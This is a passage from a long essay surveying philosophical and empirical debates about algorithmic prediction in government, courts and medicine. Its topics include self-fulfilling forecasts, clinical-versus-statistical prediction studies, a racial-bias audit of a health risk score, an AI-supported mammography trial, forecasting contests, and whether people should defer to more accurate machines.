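Danaher presents the case for algorithms fairly. They can find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and in some fields they predict better than experts do. They might also reduce the influence of officials' unconscious biases. He therefore doesn't want to simply dismantle them, and looks for ways to keep people involved. Human review is the obvious option, but most reviewers would need specialists to explain the system, which would replace rule by algorithm with rule by experts. Giving every citizen a personal AI assistant might not help either. Danaher cites chess teams that paired people with computers, in which top human players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the machine too often.

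The best reply to Danaher is that public decisions were often opaque long before computers. Few patients could follow why a drug was approved, and an experienced official may be unable to say what prompted a decision. Ludwig and Mullainathan needed a neural network to discover that judges' jail decisions varied with how well groomed the defendants looked. By comparison, New York's score is easy to inspect. A defence lawyer can recalculate a client's 14 points in a minute and dispute the warrant that lost him 6 points, but cannot check or dispute a judge's impression of the client's face in the same way.

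Danaher anticipates part of this reply. He grants that people already defer to experts, but calls this a compromise that we should probably give up if we could, and he thinks large datasets may widen the gap between those who understand decisions and those who must live with them. That fear is reasonable, but his first premise, taken strictly, would still condemn much of modern government. It is easier to defend a weaker requirement that someone independent of the decision-makers can examine the reasons on the public's behalf. Whether his second premise holds depends on the model. An agency can satisfy him much more easily with eight published factors than with a network of millions of numbers, although the simpler model may sometimes be less accurate.

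### Decisions that people make together

People can understand a decision without having helped to make it. The political philosopher Lisa Herzog thinks that something would be missing even if algorithms were fair and unbiased. Her *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) draws on Hannah Arendt, a political thinker who had studied totalitarian rule and worried about bureaucracy. Arendt used "plurality" for the fact that people meet as equals while each remains distinct, and "natality" for the human ability to begin something new. She thought that judgment involves imagining how others would see a particular case, which lets people move beyond their own point of view.

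Herzog argues that democracies need places where people practise these abilities, and that many such places lie outside formal politics. Workplaces have provided some because managers could not fully control complex tasks and had to leave employees some freedom to organise them. Software can now give managers that control. She imagines a team in a public office that meets every day to share out its cases. If the office replaces the meeting with an allocation program, the cases still get assigned, but the staff lose their chance to ask whether they are pursuing the right goal. Each replacement may seem harmless, but together they have a large effect. Herzog expects lower-paid workers and people who depend on public services to lose their meetings, while executives keep theirs.

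She also thinks some decisions are unsuitable for algorithms because the people involved have not yet settled what they want to achieve. Her example is the treatment of drug addiction, which changed when people stopped seeing addiction as a purely medical problem and began to consider patients' social circumstances. A model trained on earlier treatment records might have found the patients most likely to complete a given treatment, but somebody had to argue that the treatment had the wrong aim.

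Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by nobody", but Herzog believes that trying to persuade an algorithm makes even less sense than trying to persuade a clerk who follows rules. The clerk might at least see that a case is unusual and take it to a superior. With an algorithm, a person can only guess which inputs would give a better result.

Herzog concedes that her reasons are *pro tanto*, meaning that they count but other considerations can outweigh them, as speed might in an emergency. She also concedes that officials with discretion may use it for private gain, and that software that takes over routine work could leave people more time to deliberate. These concessions are important because the alternative she finds most attractive, a diverse group talking face to face as equals, is often not what an algorithm replaces, for example in a New York courtroom, where one judge decides.

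She offers examples but does not measure how many opportunities for shared judgment have disappeared. Part of her supporting case is also out of date, because she describes AI's achievements as confined to single domains, and general-purpose models have since changed that. Still, a more capable machine would not by itself restore the staff's meeting, though officials can create new occasions to argue about a forecast. One example is the local table that matches Public Safety Assessment scores to conditions of release. Defendants, victims and neighbours could all dispute it before any judge applied it.

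### Forecasts that work like commands

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, set out her case in the book *Prophecy*, published in April 2026, and in an essay for The Economist the same month, *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That's bad news* (Véliz, 2026). She starts by arguing that predictions sound like descriptions but work more like commands. She draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of a speech act, an utterance that does something instead of describing something, as when an official pronounces two people married. In the Lawfare podcast *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), she gives the example of telling a friend that it will rain, which amounts to telling him to take an umbrella.

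A prediction about a person may change that person's life, whereas a forecast of rain doesn't affect the clouds. If a lender refuses a borrower credit because it predicts the borrower will get into financial trouble, the refusal can cause that trouble. Véliz notes that authorities in ancient Rome at times banned prophecies of the emperor's death because such prophecies tended to get the emperor killed.

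Véliz draws from this her most important claim about correcting errors, that self-fulfilling prophecies are like perfect crimes "because they don't produce error signals". Suppose that hiring software rates a woman as unemployable and every employer uses similar software. She gets no job, so the rating looks accurate, and there is no record of her doing the job that would expose the mistake. Véliz adds that a person can argue against a clear criterion, such as a required qualification, but has nothing to argue against when the refusal is based on a pattern in other people's data.

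Véliz goes further, claiming that no statement about the future can be a fact. Martin Cohen objects in his review for The Philosopher, *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. Her argument doesn't depend on the stronger claim. A prediction can be a guess and still have a lot of evidence behind it, and people can obey it with or without good reason.

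The idea that predictions are commands needs a more serious qualification, because the command comes from the policy that someone attaches to the prediction. If a score suggests that a man may miss court, officials can respond to the same score by jailing him or sending him a text message. If the message works, he comes to court, and the prediction proves false because people acted on it. Véliz is also too sweeping when she tells McBrien that predictions used in bail and sentencing are not falsifiable, since New York can count how many people with a given score return to court. Her point does hold for people who were never released or never hired.

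Employers had this problem before they had software. A manager who rejects an applicant on a hunch never learns how that applicant would have done either. Véliz would probably agree, because she describes bureaucracies as earlier prediction machines in a conversation recorded for an Oxford podcast (Véliz and Green, 2026, *Prophecy*). She also told McBrien that bureaucrats, who had neither divine right nor votes to justify their decisions, promoted statistics largely because numbers gave them another kind of authority.

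What may be new is that many organisations can now make the same mistake at once. Suppose that five employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant, and that their mistakes are independent. The probability that all five reject her is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0024

or about 1 in 400. If all five use one system with the same error rate, the probability is 30%. With independent employers, somebody almost always hires her, and her work then shows that the others were wrong. A shared system removes that comparison. Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes, and how often predictive systems actually hide their errors is a matter for evidence.

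Some errors do come to light. Véliz recalls that Amazon tried and later scrapped a hiring algorithm that marked down applicants whose CVs mentioned a women's football team. When the pandemic prevented British students from sitting their exams, the government used an algorithm to predict their grades, but backed down after students protested in the streets. Véliz explains that this case was unusually public and affected many people together, whereas most people rejected by an algorithm don't know about it, or don't know anyone else in the same position. If she is right, the chance of criticism depends heavily on whether those affected can find one another.

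### Seven objections on the developers' own terms

The arguments so far appeal to ideals that a developer might not share. Wang and colleagues try to show that predictive decision systems fail by their developers' own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Their target is "predictive optimization", the use of machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them accordingly. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 applications and chose eight particularly influential ones to examine. They then assessed each against seven objections:

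| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Setting higher bail because of a predicted offence can make reoffending more likely |
| The label may not match what the decision-maker cares about | ImpactPro predicts healthcare costs, although doctors care about medical need |
| The training cases may differ from the people a system assesses | Some places using the Public Safety Assessment had less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in its training data, so its thresholds led to excessive detention |
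| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Epic, a health software company, claimed accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis tool, but researchers measured 0.63 |
| Performance differs between groups, and adjusting the algorithm does not cure the underlying inequality | Oregon dropped a child welfare tool after critics raised concerns about racial bias in a similar one |
| People cannot contest the decision | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
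| People adapt to the score | A proposed kidney allocation score would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed young, which gave patients less reason to look after them |

The accuracy figures for the sepsis tool use a scale on which 0.5 is no better than chance. Developers sell these systems as a way to save staff time, but an agency that lets people contest decisions through a proper appeal gives up some of the savings, because staff have to hear it.

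Wang and colleagues conclude that people should presume any such application illegitimate until its developer explains how it avoids these flaws. Unlike Rouvroy, they treat the validity of the predictions as relevant, so a developer could in principle show that an application is legitimate.

Wang and colleagues found the flaws widely across the eight systems, though in some cases their evidence was only partial or circumstantial. They chose the eight for their influence, so the results do not show how common the flaws are among the other 39. Some of the flaws look easier to repair than they suggest. For instance, a county with little violent crime could recalculate its thresholds from its own records. All four researchers later worked with Liu and colleagues on connecting predictions with interventions, and the gap between the two was the basis of their first objection.

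A defender of prediction can also ask why only algorithms need to be justified. Judges try to predict social outcomes too. They learn from cases unlike the one they are deciding, and they may treat groups differently. If officials reject every tool that has one of these flaws, they keep a human process that may have all of them and that nobody has tested. They should therefore compare each tool with whatever it would replace. Still, one reason to demand more of software is that a single flawed product can spread widely. Hundreds of American hospitals used Epic's tool after its release in 2017, and the study that reported the lower accuracy appeared only in 2021.

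Several of these cases count against the claim that government by prediction escapes criticism altogether. Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all tool after the study and a series of news reports, Oregon withdrew its tool, and the Dutch prime minister and his cabinet resigned. But outsiders supplied much of the criticism, and it often came late. The Netherlands introduced its system in 2013, and by the time the cabinet resigned in 2021, some families owed hundreds of thousands of euros.

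### The organisation around the forecast

Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, has since argued in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that much of the public criticism focused on too narrow a question. One of the founding cases of the movement to make algorithms fair was COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Narayanan asks readers to imagine that the reporters had found no such difference. People could still object to jailing someone for a crime he has not committed, or to a score he cannot challenge.

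Criticism of hiring software for bias can displace criticism of its accuracy. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits. As far as Narayanan knows, no vendor has let independent researchers test whether its product can identify good employees. Journalists who tried one video interview tool found that it gave a candidate a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool could pass a bias audit because it treats men and women equally, even if it cannot identify good employees.

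Narayanan does not think traditional interviews are very effective either, and he suspects that some employers buy hiring software partly to avoid admitting that they don't know how to choose people. Critics often say that minor improvements to an algorithm delay deeper reform, but he concedes that this is hard to test.

He suggests studying "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning the software together with the staff, rules and procedures around it. This allows a better comparison with older institutions, since an office can ignore objections with or without a computer, and people can redesign either kind. In many of the Dutch cases, the decision depended on incorrect data and the parents had no recourse. The same software would have done much less damage if parents could have shown a clerk the correct records and the clerk could have cancelled the debt.

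## The argument that statistical prediction corrects human error

The case for statistical prediction starts from how often trained people are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites estimates that about 5% of outpatients in the United States, some 12 million adults a year, get a wrong or missed diagnosis, and that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 Americans annually. Defenders of prediction think formulas can prevent some errors like these and expose others that nobody had noticed.

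### Clinicians against formulas

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He distinguished collecting facts about a person from combining them into a forecast. Clinicians combine the facts in their heads, while a statistical rule uses a fixed procedure that always produces the same forecast from the same facts. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods in predicting outcomes such as success in training, reoffending and recovery from psychosis. By his count, the rule did at least as well as the clinicians in all but one.

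Later researchers had far more studies to draw on. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons from psychology and medicine, and found that rules were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Rules were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, depending on the analysis. In 2006 Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, who concentrated on mental health, put the rules' advantage at about 13%.

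Grove's team also found that clinicians did worse relative to statistical methods when their information included an interview. This counts against the argument that listening to a defendant at a court hearing leads to a better forecast. Hearings also have other purposes, such as letting the defendant dispute the facts, which the finding doesn't affect.

An advantage of 10% is modest, and in about half of the studies neither method was clearly better. Defenders can fairly reply that the rule is the better choice when the two methods tie, because it takes almost no effort to apply once someone has written it.

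### Why simple rules do so well

An experiment by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg helps to explain the result. He had 29 clinicians judge, from a personality test, whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a formula to each clinician's answers. These formulas imitated the clinicians and used no information about the patients' actual diagnoses. Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, later set the results beside those of two other kinds of formula. The figures are correlations with the actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

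| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average clinician | 0.28 |
| Formula imitating a clinician | 0.31 |
| Formula giving every test score equal weight | 0.34 |
| Formula with weights fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The model of the clinician did better than the clinician because it applied the clinician's own policy consistently. A tired clinician, or one who has just seen a memorable patient, may read the same test result differently from the day before. Giving each fact a better weight improved predictions more than consistency did. People often learn the outcomes of too few of their cases to work out how much each fact should count, and in Goldberg's data even equal weights worked better than the clinicians' own.

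Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which facts matter, and in which direction, but bad at adding them up.

Consistency matters more when many people do the same job. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their book *Noise* (2021), use "noise" for unwanted variation in judgments that ought to agree. They describe an insurance company whose underwriters priced the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. The three authors divide error into two parts:

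mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the judgments around their own average. Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court, and one judge estimates it at 10% and another at 40%. They are wrong by 10 and 20 percentage points, so the mean squared error is (100 + 400) / 2 = 250. Their average estimate is 25%, which is 5 points too high, and each judge is 15 points from that average. Bias contributes 5² = 25 to the error and noise contributes 15² = 225. A formula that always gave 25% would have the same bias but no noise, so its squared error would be 25, a tenth of the judges'.

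A harsh judge and a lenient one don't cancel each other out, because someone the harsh judge jails needlessly gains nothing from the other's leniency.

However, noise has one use. When decision-makers disagree, similar people get different treatment by luck, and researchers can compare their outcomes. A study of heart attack testing relied on this.

### A model as a critic of doctors

A patient comes to an emergency room with chest pain and nausea. She may have a blocked artery or only acid reflux. The definitive test is catheterization, in which a cardiologist puts an instrument into the heart's arteries. It costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause kidney failure or a stroke. A stress test is cheaper and safer, but still costs thousands. The doctor has to predict what each test would find to decide whether to order it.

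In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered one of the tests in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients later had a stent or bypass surgery. They trained a model on some of the patients to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, using up to 16,405 facts available when a patient arrived. They then ranked the remaining patients by predicted risk.

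The researchers used the model to find groups of patients whom doctors might have misjudged, then checked what had happened to those patients. They did not assume that the model was right whenever it disagreed with a doctor.

Results were on record for the patients whom doctors had tested. Testing them cost an average of about $90,000 for each year of life gained, which looked worthwhile against a common ceiling of $150,000. But the cost per year of life was about $1.35 million for the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, and $46,000 for the fifth with the highest. Under the $150,000 ceiling, the hospital could have dropped 62% of its tests.

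The untested patients were a harder problem, because nobody knew what a test would have shown. At face value, the model implied that testing those it ranked as high-risk would produce 2,738 positive results, about ten times as many as doctors had found among the patients held back for checking. Mullainathan and Obermeyer thought this implausible. One reason for the excess was that doctors had seen electrocardiograms and the model had not. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer added these heart tracings to the model for patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, including all of the untested ones at highest risk.

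So the researchers looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. Under widely used rules, doctors should consider testing if the chance of a serious heart problem or death in that time is above 2%. The rate among all eligible untested patients was 1.1%, and doctors had been right not to test most of them. In the group with the highest predicted risk, however, 15.6% had such an event and 3.3% died. That group was tiny, but the four riskiest groups, which made up 6.9% of untested patients, all had rates high enough to justify considering a test.

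A large fraction of these patients had not even had an electrocardiogram, which is cheap and harmless and helps doctors care for patients who cannot have a stent. This suggests that the doctors had missed the danger, rather than recognised it and judged the patients too frail for treatment.

The most direct evidence came from comparing shifts of staff, because some order more tests than others and which shift a patient sees is largely a matter of chance. Across all patients, arriving during a high-testing shift made no significant difference to health. Among patients with high predicted risk, those who arrived during the highest-testing shifts were about a third less likely to die in the following year, a difference of 2.5 percentage points.

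The hospital's doctors were therefore testing some patients who did not need it and failing to test others who did. Payment for each test might explain the unnecessary tests but not the missed ones. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs that doctors used too simple a picture of risk and gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. If they are right, a hospital that only tells its doctors to test less will lose valuable tests along with wasteful ones.

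The main results come from one hospital, although the researchers repeated much of the analysis on national insurance records. They did not give the model to doctors, so they could not say whether doctors would have used it well. Still, this is a clear case of a forecast leading to criticism. The model gave the researchers a list of suspicious cases, but they needed death records, clinical guidelines and an accident of scheduling to find evidence of error.

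### Auditing an explicit rule

Researchers can examine a formula in the same way as a doctor's judgment, and in some respects more easily, because they can run the formula on thousands of past patients, change one part of it and run it again.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that ranks patients for extra care by their predicted healthcare costs. News reports identified the software as ImpactPro. In the health system studied, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th.

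Obermeyer and colleagues studied the records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile of the software's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Yet Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Anyone who checked the software only against costs, which it was built to predict, would therefore have passed it. When the researchers simulated a ranking without the gap in health between Black and white patients, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

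The researchers then took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the company and the researchers built a version that predicted a combination of costs and active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. This improved the ranking, but it does not show whether sicker patients received better care.

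In a 2019 New York Times essay, Mullainathan compared this episode with a study of hiring that he and the economist Marianne Bertrand had published in 2004. To detect discrimination by employers, they had to send out thousands of invented résumés under typically Black or white names. The discrimination they found came from many managers, who might not know that they were discriminating, and it could not be corrected by changing a formula.

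The comparison makes software look a little easier to correct than it usually is, because Obermeyer's team had the inputs, the scores and the patients' later health, and outside researchers rarely get all of these. An explicit rule makes this kind of correction much easier, but people still need access to the rule and a reason to doubt it.

### A second reader for mammograms

Both studies used old records. Sánchez warns that a model's accuracy does not show that clinicians will reason more accurately when they use it, so it's important to test clinicians and the model together.

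Swedish researchers did this in a large trial of breast screening known as MASAI, for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software decided which mammograms needed two radiologists and which needed only one, and it highlighted suspicious areas for them. After 19 exclusions, the results were as follows:

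| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI-supported group had 76 more detected cancers and only seven more false alarms, while the reading workload fell by 44%.

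Screening can find tumours that would never have harmed anyone, which doctors call overdiagnosis, so a higher count is not necessarily an improvement. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, therefore counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, or about 82 cases against 93. Chance could easily explain the difference. The trial met its aim of showing that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure.

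So screening found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the others may be tumours that the next screening round would have caught, and for those the benefit depends on how much it helps to treat them earlier. Some may be overdiagnosed. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the extra detection to suggest a genuine benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is a reasonable inference, but, as Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

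Part of the benefit probably comes from people and software missing different cancers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined 95 cancers, of which at least one radiologist reading first missed 15. Six of those were lobular cancers, a type that often forms no distinct lump. The software missed eight, seven of which were distinct masses. The numbers are very small, but they may explain why a radiologist and software might do better together than two radiologists who tend to overlook the same things.

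Non-randomised studies of screening programmes elsewhere have found similar results. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 screens in a German study of 463,094 women, and from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark. Randomised trials of colonoscopy have also found higher detection with AI support.

### Forecasts under public scoring

Most doctors never see a score for their predictions. In a forecasting contest, people submit probabilities for events that have not happened yet, and the organisers publish how well each person did. A common measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

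Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and anyone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster believes that a bill has a 70% chance of passing. If she says 70%, she can expect a score of

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

If a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely but says 100% to sound confident, her expected score is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse than if she had said 70%. The score therefore rewards people for reporting what they really think.

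Experts have done poorly under this kind of scoring. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends, and reported in 2005 that simple extrapolations from the past were more accurate than their forecasts. In later forecasting contests, a small number of "superforecasters" did much better than other participants and kept doing so.

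AI systems have now almost caught up with forecasters of that quality. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a gap that luck could easily explain (p = 0.935), after leading by 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in the spring of 2026. These are head-to-head points, not Brier scores, and 0 is a tie. Professionals still took the top four individual places in the summer. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so pooling forecasts helped only when the organisers chose the forecasters well.

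In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a near tie on another test, but the superforecasters' predictions dated from 2024 and the institute had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, and it admits that its own comparisons with AI use a small sample. But it fairly points out that the questions in the Metaculus contests are short-term. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus scored 297 questions due to resolve between January and May.

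These contests partly answer the worry that nobody can criticise a forecast without understanding how the system made it. A bot that forecasts badly falls in the public rankings within months. But public ranking works best when questions resolve soon, have clear answers and concern events that the forecast doesn't affect. A bail score affects the event it predicts whenever a judge jails someone because of it.

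### Labels and broken legs

Most of the comparisons so far measure people and formulas against a recorded outcome, which can be unfair to the people. A formula predicts one label, but a doctor or a judge may be pursuing several aims, some of them unrecorded, so a choice that looks like a bad forecast may be a sensible decision. Mullainathan and Obermeyer addressed this possibility by checking whether the untested patients were too frail for treatment. It is hard to know how much unrecorded aims distort the older comparisons that Meehl and his successors collected.

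Even an accurate forecast of the right outcome may do no good if nobody knows how to help the people it identifies. Liu and colleagues cite a study of a Wisconsin system that warns schools which pupils are likely to drop out. The study found little or no effect on pupils. At Georgia State University, by contrast, a six-year randomised trial found that advising students with the help of data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Georgia State provided advice as well as data, so the gain cannot be attributed to the forecasts alone.

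The people at highest risk also may not benefit most from help. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume they do when they use risk scores to decide who gets extra care. The heart attack study is unusually convincing because differences between shifts let the researchers check that assumption, and high-risk patients did benefit from more testing.

Meehl himself gave the classic example of an expert who knows something the formula leaves out. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, as he nearly always does, but a clinician knows that the professor has just broken his leg and should obviously overrule the formula. Meehl worried that people also see such exceptions where there are none. A judge who overrides a bail score may be responding to a real exception or an imagined one.

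Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, devised a way to find out whether experts know something extra. They first sort cases into groups that look the same to the available models. A group S qualifies if, for every model f of the chosen type,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

where X is the data about a case, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. Covariance, written Cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, so the condition means that no model of this type does much to separate the outcomes within the group. The three researchers then check whether the expert's judgments still track the outcomes there. If they do, the expert is contributing something that those models cannot extract from the data.

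Suppose no model can distinguish between the chest X-rays of a group of patients, half of whom have a partly collapsed lung. A model can do no better than forecast 50% for each patient, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. If a doctor who examines the patients in person correctly judges 70% of those with the condition and 70% of those without it, the hospital could lower the score to 0.21 by forecasting 70% when the doctor says yes and 30% when the doctor says no.

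When Alur and colleagues tried this on real X-rays, the doctors were no more accurate than the models on average. But human judgment could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method identified those patients in advance. This gives experts a definite role, but it doesn't justify letting them override the model in general. A hospital that wanted to use its doctors this way would have to record their judgments before they saw the model's answer, and then score both.

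## When it is reasonable to defer to a more accurate machine

A hospital that scores its doctors and its model on the same patients may find that the model is right more often. A doctor who disagrees with the model about a patient then has to decide how much weight to give her own opinion. Philosophers have debated the same problem about human experts, whom they call epistemic authorities, meaning people better placed than you to know the truth about some subject. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, also counts a GPS navigation system as an authority, and according to *Epistemic Authority*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of her earlier book, even a strategy can be one.

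### The track-record argument

The main argument for deferring completely comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of when people should obey an authority. Linda Zagzebski extended it from action to belief, and Lackey (2018) sets out both versions in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose an adviser is right more often than I am. I could make up my own mind first, then give the adviser's view some extra weight whenever we disagree. I would then make mistakes only as often as the adviser when the extra weight changed my mind, but at my old rate when it didn't. So I can match the adviser's record only by following the adviser every time.

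Suppose that on yes-or-no questions a machine is right 90% of the time and a person 70%, and that their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to be wrong when the machine is wrong. In 100 cases we should expect:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 63 | 27 |
| Machine wrong | 7 | 3 |

The person and the machine disagree in 34 cases, and the machine is right in 27 of them. Always following the machine gives 90 right answers, and always following the person gives 70. Settling each disagreement by coin toss gives 80 on average. Following the machine except in one disagreement in ten, chosen at random, gives 88 on average.

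People find this policy hard to follow. Zagzebski discusses experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and subjects predict the next flash. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), Arnon Keren argues that Zagzebski overlooks important differences between action and belief. For example, an investor must either sell a share or keep it, whereas someone forming a belief can also suspend judgment. Keren thinks people should do so in at least some cases where they disagree with an expert. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgment too, but she accepts that someone who hates falsehood more than he loves truth may reasonably do it more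 often. In the example, following the machine through the 34 disagreements yields 27 true beliefs and 7 false ones. Suspending judgment in all of them is better only if a false belief is more than 27/7, or about 3.9, times as bad as a true one is good. A doctor can often put off a decision by ordering another test, but a judge has to decide whether a defendant goes home.

### Replacing your reasons or weighing them

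Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief gives me a reason that replaces my other reasons for or against a claim, rather than adding to them. Philosophers call this the pre-emption view. Her example is a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows she is in a hurry, but doesn't weigh that when deciding whether to stop.

Jennifer Lackey defends the rival weighing view, on which an expert's opinion is evidence to consider along with everything else one knows. Her model is the expert witness. Jurors often hear experts from both sides and then reach their own verdict, and they would serve little purpose if the experts' word were final. Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) also rejects replacing one's own reasons with an expert's judgment. He prefers that authorities help people understand the subject and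 reconsider their own reasons.

Zagzebski and Lackey both discuss a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. Zagzebski says the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority, because he is more certain that this is too many pills than that the doctor is a good guide to his health. Lackey answers that he can notice this only by weighing the advice against what he already knows. She also thinks the track-record argument fails to show that people should replace their own judgment with an authority's. A person could weigh all the evidence and still follow the authority every time, if the authority's opinion always outweighed the other evidence. That person could do even better by following the authority except when certain that it was wrong.

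Thomas Grundmann, a philosopher at the University of Cologne, defends replacing one's own judgment with an authority's instead of averaging the two. He argues in *Facing Epistemic Authorities* that we can't give the authority whatever weight ensures that its view prevails, because the weight should reflect how trustworthy the authority is. Suppose an expert thinks a claim is 55% likely, a layperson thinks it is 10% likely, and the layperson trusts the expert twice as much as herself. Her weighted average is (2 × 0.55 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.40, so she ends up doubting a claim that the expert thinks is probably true.

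However, there is nothing arbitrary about the weights in the 90% and 70% example. If yes and no were equally likely to begin with, the machine's answer has odds of 9:1 in its favour and the person's has odds of 7:3. When they disagree, the odds for the machine's answer are

(9/1) ÷ (7/3) = 27/7

or 79%. When they agree, the odds are (9/1) × (7/3) = 21, or about 95%. Someone who weighs the two opinions correctly will therefore give the same answers as someone who replaces her own opinion with the machine's. The difference is that she also knows which answers are less certain.

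The dispute depends largely on whether the authority has already used what the layperson knows. Under Grundmann's definition, an authority has very likely considered all of the layperson's relevant evidence. If the expert in his example has done so, and such forecasts are reliable, 55% is the best estimate, and moving to 40% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.2475 to 0.27. But if the layperson knows something the expert doesn't, as Meehl's clinician knew about the broken leg, 55% is no longer the best estimate and she has good reason to depart from it.

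Lackey's policy of making exceptions is worth following only if people are right more often than the machine in the cases where they feel certain. Grundmann doubts that they are. He cites work by the psychologist David Dunning suggesting that incompetent people often feel confident because a judgment comes easily or fits what they already believe. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for instance, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which has a car behind it. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and lets the contestant switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, but about 85% of people refuse because the two remaining doors seem equally good.

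Grundmann thinks Kant's advice to use one's own understanding misleads people when they apply it without limits. He still allows that they can use reasons from outside the subject. A layperson who can't assess a biologist's denial that a virus causes AIDS can find out that other scientists examined his arguments and rejected them. Independent tests and records of past errors could give people similar reasons for trusting or doubting a machine. Grundmann has since defended replacing one's own judgment with an expert's more fully in a book, *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026).

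### Four conditions for withholding deference

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies this debate to AI systems that are demonstrably more reliable than their users. He argues that three familiar objections to replacement are stronger when the authority is a machine.

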